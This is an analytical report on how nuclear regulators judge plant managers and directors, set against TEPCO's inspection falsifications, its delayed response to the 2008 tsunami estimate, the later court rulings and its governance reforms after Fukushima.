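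TECDOC-1024 recommends that each company first define the competencies its managers need. A competency here is a group of characteristics, values, knowledge and skills that leads to superior performance and shows in a person's behaviour. The document suggests 13, including decision-making, communication, developing staff, managing change, safety management and technical expertise. The company should ask its current managers which competencies matter, study where its performance is poor, and ask people who did not write the list to check it.

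It can then test candidates against the list in three ways. Psychological assessment covers personality and attitudes, including attitudes to nuclear safety. A structured interview covers the competencies the post requires. An assessment centre is a set of exercises that resemble the tasks of the new job. At least two trained evaluators usually watch each candidate and rate them separately before agreeing on a result. Candidates who fail should be told what they need to improve.

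In one type of exercise, the candidate has to deal with a tray of documents. Suppose there are thirty, with an hour to read them. Among the budget papers and staff complaints are three short reports, written weeks apart, about clogged filters on the radiation monitors. One candidate approves new filters each time and finishes early. Another notices that the filters contain rust and asks where it comes from. Davis-Besse's managers had similar evidence for years and did not find the source, so the exercise tests something their qualifications would not have shown. As with other exercises, though, candidates may behave differently at work.

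TECDOC-1024 recommends continuing to assess managers after their appointment, judging them by their own performance and the plant's results, and asking their colleagues and subordinates as well as their superiors. It also recommends linking appraisals directly to rewards, although ONR's inspectors recognise that a badly designed bonus can discourage managers from reporting problems.

The IAEA acknowledges that management skills are harder to measure objectively than technical ones and vary more between organisations. A company's senior managers approve the list of competencies, and its most successful managers may help check it. This should produce a realistic list at a well-run company, but at one like Philadelphia Electric in 1986, where executives accepted low standards, it could have helped them select more people like themselves.

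The IAEA published TECDOC-1024 in June 1998, the same month the NRC's commissioners stopped their staff's work on measuring management. The two decisions are compatible because TECDOC-1024 advises companies on choosing their own managers and does not recommend that regulators choose them.

### How the standards take effect

Countries apply the standards mainly through their own rules. In 2019, NRC staff compared the latest version of Regulatory Guide 1.8 with nine IAEA documents, including TECDOC-1024 and the predecessor of SSG-75, and found it consistent with them. The agreement was loose, since the American guide does not require assessment centres or appraisals by subordinates.

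The IAEA also sends teams of foreign experts to countries that invite them. OSART missions, like the one to Heysham 2, examine how a plant is run, including its leadership and training. Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions examine the regulator. Both teams compare what they find with the standards and make recommendations, and a team usually returns to check progress. The host country can reject the advice, but it then has to explain why to its peers.

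In January 2016, an IRRS mission to Japan advised the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which the government had created after the Fukushima accident, to attract competent and experienced staff and to develop their skills through training, research and international cooperation. A regulator that still needs to attract such staff would struggle to judge a company's senior managers, because it would first need people whose judgement the industry respected.

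The third route is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996. Its members must take appropriate steps to ensure that every nuclear installation has enough qualified staff, with suitable education and training, throughout its life. Unlike the standards, this duty is legally binding. Normally every three years, each country reports on how it meets its obligations, and the others send questions about the report and discuss it at a review meeting. The treaty has no penalties for a poor report and does not require anyone to approve managers by name.

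### Finland's responsible manager

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act requires a licensee to appoint a responsible manager and a deputy for each main stage of a plant's life: construction, operation and decommissioning. According to the English translation on Finlex, the state's legal database, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) must approve a candidate for the post, and the candidate must agree to take it, before the licensee can appoint them. The company must propose a candidate when it applies for the licence, so STUK can consider the person and the plant together.

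The responsible manager must ensure that the company follows the law, the licence conditions and STUK's regulations on safety, security, emergencies and the control of nuclear material. The company must give the manager sufficient authority and "a real opportunity to bear the responsibility". For example, if head office has to approve every large purchase and keeps refusing the manager's request to replace an unreliable backup generator, STUK could question whether the manager has the authority that the law requires, even if the manager is excellent.

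The Act's two sections on personnel and the responsible manager set no minimum number of years and no examination for this post. STUK can add detail in its own regulations on management and personnel, but approval still depends on its judgement of the candidate. STUK also approves control room operators and the people responsible for emergency arrangements, security and nuclear material, along with the deputies for those three posts.

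STUK may withdraw its approval if the responsible manager neglects these duties and the company does not propose a replacement. The company can therefore resolve the problem by nominating somebody else, which is probably quicker than a formal dispute. STUK must consult the manager and the company before making a final decision. Because the power depends on neglect, it does not obviously cover a conscientious manager who turns out not to understand the plant well enough.

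The Act dates from 1987 and was still in force in June 2026, when Parliament voted to remove its ban on nuclear explosives, according to Kaleva's *Ydinaseille mahdollistui pääsy Suomeen, eduskunta hyväksyi lain* (2026). The government also plans to replace the whole Act, and World Nuclear News' *Finnish nuclear laws to be revised* gave 2028 as the expected date for the new law. STUK will rewrite its regulations at the same time, according to its *Plan for environmental assessment of regulations issued under the Nuclear Energy Act* (2025), so the details of the post could change.

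### Germany's tests of reliability and knowledge

Under Germany's Atomic Energy Act, the authorities may license a nuclear plant only if they know of no facts that cast doubt on the reliability of the applicant or of the people responsible for building the plant, managing it and supervising its operation. The people in these roles must also have the necessary specialist knowledge. The authorities of the federal states make the decision under federal supervision. A federal guideline sets out how plant managers, department heads and shift staff prove their knowledge.

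Reliability here means that a person can be trusted to do the job properly, and the authorities judge it largely from past conduct. An engineer who had falsified leak tests, as staff did at Three Mile Island before the accident, could be judged unreliable despite knowing the plant perfectly. Knowledge is a separate requirement, so an honest person who lacked it would not qualify either.

German law has a more drastic remedy than Finnish law. The authority may revoke a plant's licence if a condition for the licence no longer holds and the company does not correct the problem within a reasonable time. It can also issue less severe orders. The threat of revocation gives a company a strong reason to replace an unsuitable manager, but closing a power station over one appointment would be hard to justify unless the company refused to act.

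At the Krümmel plant near Hamburg, doubts about the plant's management led to doubts about the whole company. In July 2009, a transformer fault shut the reactor down soon after it restarted from a two-year closure. The operator, Vattenfall, had not installed a monitoring device as agreed with the regulator, and Vattenfall removed the plant manager. The state government then reconsidered whether Vattenfall itself was reliable. The reactor was still shut when Germany ended its right to operate in 2011, after Fukushima, so it is unknown whether the government would have revoked the licence on those grounds.

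Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023 and does not allow new ones. Its tests of reliability and knowledge now matter mainly for dismantling old plants, which also requires a licence.

### Canada's certified posts

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission also certifies individuals, but only in less senior positions. At power plants it certifies reactor operators, control room shift supervisors, shift managers and the health physicist responsible for radiation protection. The licensee applies on the person's behalf and must show that they have the right qualifications, have completed the training and passed the examinations, and can do the job. A certificate lasts five years, and the Commission can withdraw it earlier.

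The Canadian regulator checks health physicists before they start the job, whereas the NRC learned through inspections of unqualified radiation protection managers, who hold a similar post. For more senior managers, Canadian licensees must tell the Commission who is responsible for managing the licensed work and report any changes, but they do not need its approval for each person.

| | Finland | Germany | Canada |
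|---|---|---|---|
| Most senior operating post the state judges | Responsible manager | People responsible for managing the plant | Shift manager |
| Test | Suitability for the post, in STUK's judgement | Reliability and specialist knowledge | Qualifications, training, examinations and ability to do the job |
| Who decides | STUK | State licensing authority | Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission |
| How approval can end | STUK withdraws it for neglect if the company proposes no replacement | Authority issues orders or, as a last resort, revokes the plant's licence | Commission withdraws the certificate |

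### The case for and against approval by name

The most obvious benefit of approval by name is that someone outside the company reviews the candidate before the appointment. A company in a hurry may persuade itself that a popular executive will learn on the job, but a regulator has less reason to agree. The regulator also knows exactly whom to hold responsible. In a large company with a plant manager, a site vice-president, regional managers and a chief nuclear officer, each may think a decision was somebody else's.

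Finland's requirement that the manager have real authority may matter more than the check on the candidate. A good plant manager can still fail if head office controls the money and ignores warnings. The rule gives the manager a legal argument against their employer, and losing a manager whom the regulator trusts would be awkward for the company. But this protection works only if the manager is willing to use it, and one who hopes to become chief executive may not be.

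The main objection to approving managers by name is that the regulator shares responsibility for the appointment, so it may be slow to criticise someone it has approved. The same objection applied to licensing American executives. The law can say that the company remains responsible, as SSG-75 does, but a bad choice would still embarrass the regulator. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by having different people approve managers and inspect plants, and by recording exactly what it had checked. Approval based only on education, experience and past conduct would be no evidence that the manager had good judgement.

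The cost of the reviews is a weaker objection. Finland has five power reactors, run by two companies, so STUK has few managers to review. The United States has more than 50 nuclear power sites. If each changed its plant manager every three years, the NRC would review fewer than 20 candidates a year, far fewer than the number of operators it already examines. Delay could be a bigger problem, especially after a sudden resignation, but Finland deals with this by requiring an approved deputy.

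It is unclear whether the regulator would choose managers better than the company does. It can reliably check for a degree or a clean disciplinary record, but the managers at Davis-Besse did not obviously lack either. An assessment centre would test judgement more directly, but a company could run one without the regulator. No good comparison shows that countries that approve managers by name have safer plants, because these countries have few reactors, serious accidents are rare, and their regulators differ in many other ways.

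Approval by name therefore looks more useful for excluding clearly unsuitable people and protecting a manager's authority than for identifying the best candidate. Both aims are still worthwhile, particularly at a new company with no track record. A regulator with few experienced staff would do better to start with rules it can check, such as minimum experience and honest disclosure of past misconduct, and let the company choose among the candidates who meet them.

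None of the three countries requires the regulator to approve every director's competence. Germany comes closest, because the licensee itself must be reliable, and the conduct of a company's legal representatives can affect whether it is judged so. The Finnish sections on approved posts do not mention directors, and Canada certifies only posts well below them. This gap matters most when a company's leaders cause the problem. At Peach Bottom, a regulator with the power to approve only the plant manager could have rejected one candidate after another while Everett and Austin kept their jobs.

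## TEPCO's managers and board before the Fukushima accident

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was Japan's largest power company and the licensee of three nuclear plants with 17 reactors. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded one of the plants, Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted. The executives in charge of TEPCO's nuclear division were experienced engineers who would probably have met the minimum requirements in American or international guidance. At least one had known since June 2008 that a tsunami might rise well above the level of the site.

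### The falsified inspection records

In July 2000 the ministry that regulated nuclear power asked TEPCO about an 11-year-old inspection at Fukushima Daiichi. A whistleblower from General Electric (GE), which had designed some of the reactors, had told the ministry about concealed cracks. According to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*, correspondence continued until May 2002, when GE told TEPCO there might be 24 more cases. The total eventually reached 29. Staff had deleted problems and repairs from inspection records and falsified the dates when they had found faults.

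The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the ministry, published the cases on 29 August 2002 and judged that none posed a serious direct threat to safety. By then the ministry had known of the allegations for two years. Nuclear Engineering International accused the ministry of effectively concealing what TEPCO had done.

TEPCO's chairman, its president, the executive vice-president for nuclear power and two senior counsellors resigned. Four of the five stayed on as advisers. The company also disciplined 35 people in its nuclear sections, according to TEPCO (2002). One of them was Ichiro Takekuro, the superintendent of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, who lost 30% of his salary for six months. He later became chief nuclear officer.

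TEPCO gave a frank explanation in *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants*. It said that maintenance staff wanted to restart reactors on schedule and feared that reporting a fault would cause delay. They were overconfident that they understood nuclear power best, so they thought they didn't have to report anything they considered harmless. Internal checks had failed, and the nuclear sections had become a closed group in which nobody could express their own opinion.

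TEPCO's *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002) shows that Tsunehisa Katsumata headed the committee that investigated these problems. He then became president. According to Modern Power Systems, he told reporters that the company "should start again from zero". TEPCO's leader for the next several years therefore knew what had gone wrong in its nuclear division.

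More cases came to light in the winter of 2006–07. TEPCO discovered that cooling-water data at Fukushima Daiichi had been false since the late 1980s, and the ministry responded in December by ordering it to review its old records. Dawn reported that staff at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had also faked a test in 1992, when an emergency cooling pump failed during a government inspection. The time limit for punishing the company had probably passed.

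### The 2007 earthquake

In July 2007 an earthquake struck near TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the largest nuclear plant in the world, and shook it harder than its designers had allowed for. The safety systems shut down the running reactors, but none of the plant's seven reactors restarted until 2009, and TEPCO made a loss.

The earthquake gave TEPCO's managers good reason to distrust old assumptions about natural hazards, but it also took up their engineers' time. In September 2006 NISA had asked every company to check its plants against new seismic guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. TEPCO later said its staff had been too busy with the lessons of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa even to set a date for the final report on this check. The small group that assessed tsunamis worked in the department's earthquake restoration centre.

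### The estimate of 15.7 metres

That group had to decide which earthquakes to assume. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method that assumed no large tsunami would start off Fukushima and gave a maximum height of less than six metres at the plant. Five months later the government's earthquake research headquarters published a "long-term evaluation", which concluded that a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. It put the chance of one somewhere in the whole zone at about 20% in thirty years.

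*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses court records to reconstruct what followed. By the end of 2007, the civil engineers had decided to use the long-term evaluation. In spring 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and their switchboards and most of their backup generators were on the ground floor or in the basement. TEPCO's engineers understood that water even one metre above the ground would cut off the electricity needed to control and cool the reactors.

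In June the engineers took the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer. The Mainichi's *TEPCO staffer testifies execs put off tsunami measures at Fukushima plant* (2018) reported one engineer's testimony that Muto's initial instructions sounded like an order to prepare for a sea wall. The engineer was so confident that he had told colleagues to expect major building work.

But on 31 July, Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the long-term evaluation, and to keep the old tsunami height until the study was finished. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami group, testified that he "lost heart". Takao's superior, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as a way to buy time. A third engineer expected the study to confirm that large tsunamis were possible, because nobody had any technical grounds for rejecting the government's evaluation.

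TEPCO defended Muto's decision by saying that the figure came from a trial calculation. There was no established model of an earthquake source off Fukushima, so the engineers had used one from an 1896 earthquake farther north. Nuclear Engineering International quoted TEPCO's objection that this assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model. Experts did disagree about the long-term evaluation. A second calculation, based on a ninth-century tsunami, gave 9.2 metres. TEPCO wanted more research on that too, because its surveys had found old tsunami deposits in northern Fukushima but none farther south.

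Asking for a study was defensible, but leaving the plant unprotected until it was finished is much harder to defend. When the civil engineers proposed a joint team to plan countermeasures in 2009, the manager responsible for equipment asked how anyone could give manufacturers the problem without an agreed water level. Sakai conceded that this was reasonable. The level would not be agreed until the society reported, and it had not reported when the tsunami came.

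Japan Atomic Power, in which TEPCO held shares, did not wait and fitted waterproof doors and barriers at its Tokai Daini plant between December 2008 and September 2009. According to Okuyama, the work cost 33 million yen, roughly $350,000 at the time.

### Who knew about it

| Executive | Post in 2008 | Background | What the executive is known to have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masao Yoshida | Head of the nuclear asset management department | Nuclear engineering degree | An early estimate of 12 to 13 metres in March 2008, and later the full result |
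| Sakae Muto | Deputy chief nuclear officer | Nuclear engineering degree; expert in fuel and safety analysis | The full result in June 2008 |
| Ichiro Takekuro | Executive vice-president and chief nuclear officer | Engineer; former plant superintendent | The full result, between October 2008 and June 2010 |
| Tsunehisa Katsumata | President, then chairman from June | Economics degree | A paper on raising the assumed tsunami height, in February 2008 |
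| Masataka Shimizu | President from June | Economics degree | Unclear |

The dates for Takekuro come from press reports of TEPCO's statements in August 2011. *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008* reports that he received the results after the company sent its request to the society that October, and Japan Report Plus (2011) gives June 2010 as the latest date.

The paper for Katsumata's meeting in February 2008 predated the 15.7 metre figure and listed possible measures, such as waterproofing buildings and sealing the holes where pipes entered them. CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, maintains in its *News Watch* that TEPCO's executive committee had approved the measures that its nuclear managers then put off. If so, Muto delayed measures his superiors had already accepted. The criminal courts did not hold the executives responsible on that basis.

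The executive committee was smaller than the board of directors. The claim that the full board never discussed the estimate comes from Japan Report Plus, a blog that reposted a press report. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits Okuyama's account, in which the decisive meeting took place inside the nuclear division. *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant* reports that an internal document from 2008 described measures against a higher tsunami as "indispensable". A director who saw only the request to the society would have thought the company was handling a scientific question in an orderly way.

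Information did not easily reach TEPCO's senior managers. The tsunami specialists apparently had only two chances to discuss the risk with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could meet senior engineers in the smoking room. He also warned one of them not to bring a proposal to a meeting until about 80% of the departments concerned supported it. Such customs also exist outside TEPCO and Japan, but they work better for routine business than for raising an unwelcome number from a junior department.

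### What a qualification rule would have caught

Muto would have met a requirement for a technical degree and ten years' experience, and Takekuro and Yoshida probably would have too. Such a rule could have excluded Katsumata and Shimizu from the presidency, but neither of them made the July 2008 decision.

Muto and Yoshida knew about reactors but had to judge a question about earthquakes. Yoshida later told government investigators that he was "almost an amateur" on tsunamis. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that he had felt uncomfortable with the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate and thought it unrealistic to protect against a wave that high. He admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for rejecting the estimate. General experience in nuclear power may have made things worse by giving these managers the standing to overrule people who knew more.

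A British-style analysis of roles comes closer to addressing the problem. If TEPCO had listed "deciding which natural hazards the plant must withstand" as a safety role, it would have had to ask whether Muto was competent to do it, and an honest answer might have required the civil engineers' agreement or an outside review. But TEPCO would have carried out that analysis itself. Germany's reliability test might have cast doubt on promoting Takekuro after the 2002 scandal, although the disciplinary list does not show that he personally falsified anything.

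The executives also had to weigh small probabilities. According to Okuyama, the company's calculations in summer 2008 put a tsunami of more than 10 metres at about once in tens of thousands of years, and a court later found evidence of an estimate slightly below once in 10,000 years by the end of 2010. An event expected once in 10,000 years has about a 1 in 500 chance of happening over twenty years, a risk a businessman might reasonably accept for many kinds of loss. Nuclear designers, however, commonly disregard an event only if they expect it less than once in a million years. TEPCO had published a much lower figure for severe damage to the containment at Units 1 to 4, between 1.0 and 1.5 times in 100 million years, but the figure excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. An examination, unlike experience alone, could test whether an executive would notice such an omission.

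The first days of the accident provide evidence for both sides. On 14 March 2011 Shimizu, the economist, told Yoshida, by then the site superintendent, to follow a government adviser's method for cooling Unit 2, although engineers at the site and at head office preferred another. A rule on who may give technical orders in an emergency would have stopped him. But two days earlier Takekuro, the former plant superintendent, had told Yoshida to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1 because the prime minister had not yet approved it. Yoshida ignored the instruction.

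### The chief reactor engineer

Japanese law already required each licensee to appoint a chief reactor engineer, who had to pass a state examination and obtain a personal licence. The engineer supervised the safety of operations, and staff had to obey the engineer's safety instructions. The government could order the company to dismiss an engineer who broke the law. On paper the post was strong, because it combined a personal qualification, as in the American control room, with a duty to intervene.

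The law's main weakness was its scope. It concerned the operation of a reactor, while Muto's decision concerned the assumptions behind the reactor's design, and he made it at head office in Tokyo. Operators could follow every instruction correctly in a plant whose generators were in the wrong place. The examination covered reactor theory, design, control, fuel, radiation protection and law, so passing it did not make anyone an expert on tsunamis. No chief reactor engineer appears in Okuyama's account of the 2008 decision.

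TEPCO chose its chief reactor engineers from its own staff and controlled their later careers. They were in post during the years when TEPCO's staff falsified inspection records, and the company concluded in 2002 that people in its nuclear sections could not express their own opinions. A licence could not easily overcome these constraints. The engineer would also have needed access to the directors, a right to question the design, and some assurance of still having a job after an unwelcome report.

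### What the investigations found

Japan's parliament appointed a commission of ten people, including a seismologist, a journalist and a local resident, which held 900 hours of hearings. Its July 2012 report called the accident "clearly 'man-made'", and Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the commission's conclusion that regulators and TEPCO's management had "deliberately postponed" decisions. The commission said the company's governance was bureaucratic and lacked a sense of responsibility. It also said TEPCO had great influence over the regulator but passed responsibility back to the regulator when something went wrong.

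Nuclear Engineering International reported that the commission called this relationship "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the companies it was supposed to control. The 2002 scandal supports that view, as does an episode just before the accident, although it involved a different part of the government. On 3 March 2011, TEPCO and other power companies met officials who were preparing a new edition of the long-term evaluation, and TEPCO asked them to soften a passage about repeated huge tsunamis. A revised draft five days later added that there was not enough data to be sure. TEPCO maintains that it only wanted the text to be accurate.

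According to The Hindu, TEPCO gave NISA a paper on 7 March about studies that suggested a tsunami could reach about 10 metres, and promised to review its defences by mid-April. The tsunami that came four days later was about 14 metres high. TEPCO's executives had little reason to expect NISA to close a plant if they failed to act, as the NRC had done at Peach Bottom when that company's executives would not act.

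A separate committee appointed by the government emphasized deliberate delay less. According to Rappler, it blamed a "myth of nuclear safety", shared by the companies and the government, that severe accidents did not happen in Japan. It also found that TEPCO's departments worked in isolation and that people did not see the whole situation. This explains why no one combined the civil engineers' wave estimate with the electrical engineers' knowledge of the basements, but it explains Muto's decision less convincingly, since he had heard from the specialists directly.

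TEPCO first defended itself, concluding in June 2012, while Katsumata was still chairman, that its employees could not possibly have imagined such an earthquake and tsunami. Takafumi Anegawa, an engineer whom the company had recalled from its electric vehicle department after the accident, thought TEPCO could never run a reactor again if it showed no more remorse than that. He began a new analysis on his own initiative. Some departments fought it because they thought an admission would betray former executives who might face lawsuits.

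TEPCO published the result in March 2013, after the state had taken control of the company. In this version, TEPCO admitted that its safety culture had not been good and that waterproof battery rooms or backup power sources might have prevented the worst releases. Before outside reviews, some employees had tried harder to avoid criticism than to learn from it. Under the plan, middle managers were to speak up if a nuclear leader neglected safety.

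That advice doesn't fit the events of 2008 well, because the civil engineers had spoken up and a more senior manager had overruled them. Okuyama found that neither the 2013 plan nor the earlier investigations described how this happened. Prosecutors had gathered the details by 2013, but the public learned them only between 2017 and 2019, when the engineers testified in a criminal trial.

### What the directors should have known

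| Date | Court | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal charges against Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto | Acquitted all three |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Evacuees' claims against the state | Held that the state was not liable |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders' suit against five former executives | Ordered four to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen |
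| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Criminal appeal | Upheld the acquittals |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Final criminal appeal | Upheld the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Appeal in the shareholders' suit | Cancelled the award |

Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a panel of citizens twice voted to indict, so court-appointed lawyers prosecuted the three men for professional negligence. They were charged over the deaths of 44 patients after a hospital evacuation and injuries to several people in explosions. The District Court doubted that the long-term evaluation was "objectively reliable", according to CNIC. The Supreme Court agreed that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, Newsday reported. The acquittals became final on 11 March 2025, fourteen years after the accident. The Japan Times (2025) noted that nobody would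 face criminal responsibility. Katsumata had died in October 2024. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, law professor 前田 (2025) considered the outcome consistent with the courts' usual approach to negligence.

The shareholders sued on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to TEPCO. They argued that the directors should have heeded the research and taken measures such as moving an emergency power source to higher ground. The former executives replied that the risk was unpredictable and the studies were not credible.

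In July 2022 the District Court largely accepted the shareholders' case. It held Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto liable for about $97 billion, far more than any of them could have paid. It cleared Akio Komori, a former head of the Fukushima plant. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges found that the other four "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety". In the court's view, a nuclear accident could ruin the country, so the directors of a nuclear company could not simply put off a decision while experts argued.

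The Tokyo High Court reversed this ruling on 6 June 2025 and rejected all of the shareholders' claims, which they had increased to 23.4 trillion yen on appeal, according to the judgment published by Courts in Japan. The judges held that the defendants could not have foreseen the tsunami before the earthquake. They found that the long-term evaluation was not "pressing data" that required immediate action, according to *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat. But the judges also affirmed that operators have a public duty to prevent accidents on the basis of the latest findings, and that the former executives bore a heavy social responsibility, according to a passage quoted in Greens Japan's *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a protest against the ruling.

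Both courts knew about the 15.7 metre estimate, but they disagreed about how reliable a warning must be before a director has to act on it. The High Court's standard seems reasonable if acting means closing a power station, since a director who did that after every disputed study would soon have closed them all. CNIC's account of the reasoning also mentions the effect of a shutdown on electricity supplies and prices. But the standard is too demanding for measures such as waterproof doors. A warning that does not justify a shutdown may still justify spending a few hundred thousand dollars, as Japan Atomic Power had decided in 2008.

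It is less certain that cheap measures would have been enough. Waterproof doors might have failed under a 14-metre wave, and some equipment stood outside. In 2022 the Supreme Court cleared the state by three votes to one on a similar argument, that a sea wall designed for the estimated tsunami would probably not have kept out the real one. Lower courts have followed the ruling ever since. On 2 September 2026, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees about 90 million yen in total but held that government action could hardly have prevented the accident (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, Xinhua news agency).

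TEPCO has to pay because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for damage even if nobody proves it was at fault. Shareholders must meet a much higher standard to hold its former directors liable. After the High Court ruling, a director who responds to a frightening but disputed estimate by asking for another study may be legally safer than the 2022 judgment suggested. The shareholders said they would appeal, but no Supreme Court ruling on their suit was known as of early December 2026.

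## How TEPCO's management was reformed and tested after 2011

The Japanese state took control of TEPCO in 2012 because the company could not pay for the accident on its own. TEPCO then acquired a new board, a committee of outside experts and an internal safety inspectorate. All three could question its executives, but unlike the Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan's new regulator, they could not keep a reactor shut. The Authority examined TEPCO's leaders in 2017, before deciding whether to let them run the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and again in 2023, after the plant's security had failed.

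### The new board and its advisers

In 2012 TEPCO adopted a company structure that separates supervision from management. The directors appoint and can dismiss the president and other executive officers. Committees made up mostly of outsiders nominate directors, audit the company and set executives' pay. The chairman also came from outside, and by 2017 Takashi Kawamura, a former chairman of Hitachi, held the post.

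Outside directors still need advice on what to ask about a reactor. Tomoaki Kobayakawa, who became president in 2017, wrote to the regulator that August that the board would supervise him with guidance from nuclear experts (小早川, *本年7月10日の原子力規制委員会との意見交換に関する回答*, 2017). He named the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee and the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office as the sources of that guidance.

| Body | Reported to | What it could stop |
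|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Shareholders, mainly the state | Any plan of the president's, and the president's career |
| Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee | The board | Nothing, though its members could criticise TEPCO in public |
| Nuclear Safety Oversight Office | The board until March 2015, then the president | Nothing directly; it advised those who could |
| Japan Nuclear Safety Institute | The companies that belong to it | Nothing directly; it reviews plants and recommends improvements |
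| Nuclear Regulation Authority | No one in the industry | A restart, or any movement of nuclear fuel |

TEPCO set up the monitoring committee in September 2012. Its first members included Dale Klein, a former chairman of the NRC, and Masafumi Sakurai, who had sat on the parliamentary commission on the accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco launches reformation*. The committee was to meet every two months and monitor a reform task force led by TEPCO's president, as Eco-Business' *TEPCO established in-house groups for nuclear reform* reported.

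The oversight office was closer to a British internal regulator. TEPCO placed it directly under the board (*Establishment of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office*, 2013), and John Crofts, a former safety director at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, became its head. Its staff of about 20 oversaw the president and the nuclear division, made suggestions to them, and reported to the directors (TEPCO's *Overview of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office*).

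That arrangement lasted less than two years. In April 2015 the office began reporting to the president, and Crofts became an executive himself, the first foreigner to hold such a post at a Japanese power company. According to TEPCO's *Appointment of John Crofts in the position of Managing Executive Officer* (2015), the change would bring the office closer to the plants and involve it more directly in decisions. This probably made its advice more useful to the president, but it also gave the president more control over bad news about the president's own decisions, the same weakness as at Peach Bottom.

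The industry founded the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI) in November 2012 and modelled it on INPO. It replaced an institute that had already carried out peer reviews of TEPCO before the accident. In his 2017 letter, Kobayakawa listed JANSI with INPO and the World Association of Nuclear Operators as organisations that TEPCO would learn from, but he did not describe JANSI as able to hold him to account.

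### Training for executives

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (March 2013) attributed the accident partly to the nuclear division's belief that safety was already assured and that management's main task was to keep the reactors running. According to the plan, staff also feared that announcing a new risk would lead regulators and local people to demand excessive measures or a long shutdown.

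The first of the plan's six management measures called for every corporate officer, including those outside the nuclear division, to be trained in nuclear safety and to have their safety awareness evaluated periodically and objectively. A later TEPCO progress report mentions discussions of the accident between top managers and nuclear leaders, training in accident prevention, and IAEA workshops on assessing safety culture.

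TEPCO's evaluations of its officers' safety awareness went further than American federal rules. But TEPCO designed them itself, and the plan's summary gives no pass mark or consequence for a poor result. Safety awareness is also hard to test, because executives soon learn which answers sound right.

### The seven questions of 2017

In 2013, TEPCO applied to restart units 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa under the stricter standards introduced after the accident. The law required the Authority to check that the applicant was technically capable of running a reactor. Because TEPCO had caused the Fukushima accident, the Authority decided to extend the check to its safety culture and general suitability as an operator.

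On 10 July 2017 the commissioners met Kawamura, Kobayakawa and another executive, gave them seven principles and asked for written answers. Kobayakawa replied on 25 August, and the commissioners questioned the executives again five days later. The last column of the table comes from the Authority's second review, *東京電力ホールディングス株式会社の原子炉設置者としての適格性に係る判断（平成29年12月27日）の再確認結果* (2023).

| The Authority's principle | Kobayakawa's answer in 2017 | What the Authority found in 2023 |
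|---|---|---|
| A company that cannot finish cleaning up Fukushima Daiichi is not qualified to run this plant | TEPCO would lead the work and answer to the people affected | Work was continuing, with minor breaches of the plan |
| It must be able to afford both plants | He would find the money for any further safety measures | No safety work left undone for lack of money |
| Safety comes before profit | He had no intention whatever of putting profit first | No sign that cost had decided questions about safety work |
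| It must act on risks that are still uncertain | TEPCO had been wrong to neglect its tsunami defences because it thought a larger wave unlikely | Measures against serious risks taken without delay |
| Meeting the regulations is only the minimum | TEPCO would learn from others and reward staff proposals | Proposals, drills and risk studies had improved safety |
| A reorganisation that moves responsibility needs a new application | He would remain responsible for nuclear safety | He received the information he needed and acted on it |
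| Differing views inside the company must reach those who decide | Executives would visit the plant more and share information | A company-wide system collected problems and corrected them |

The fourth principle goes straight to Muto's decision in July 2008 to wait for more research.

The Authority also made sure that TEPCO's promises would bind future managers. Its December 2017 decision records that both sides accepted this and three other points: TEPCO's board had formally approved the reply, the reply had the same standing as the application itself, and TEPCO had made its promises to the public as well as to the regulator.

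Two commissioners spent two days at the plant in July and interviewed the site director, chief reactor engineers, workers and contractors. The director told them that in an emergency he would act on his own judgement instead of waiting for instructions from head office. The Authority also wrote to the minister of economy, trade and industry, whose ministry supervised TEPCO's business plan, to check that government control would not undermine the company's responsibility for safety. The minister replied that he had no objection to the promises and would see that TEPCO kept them.

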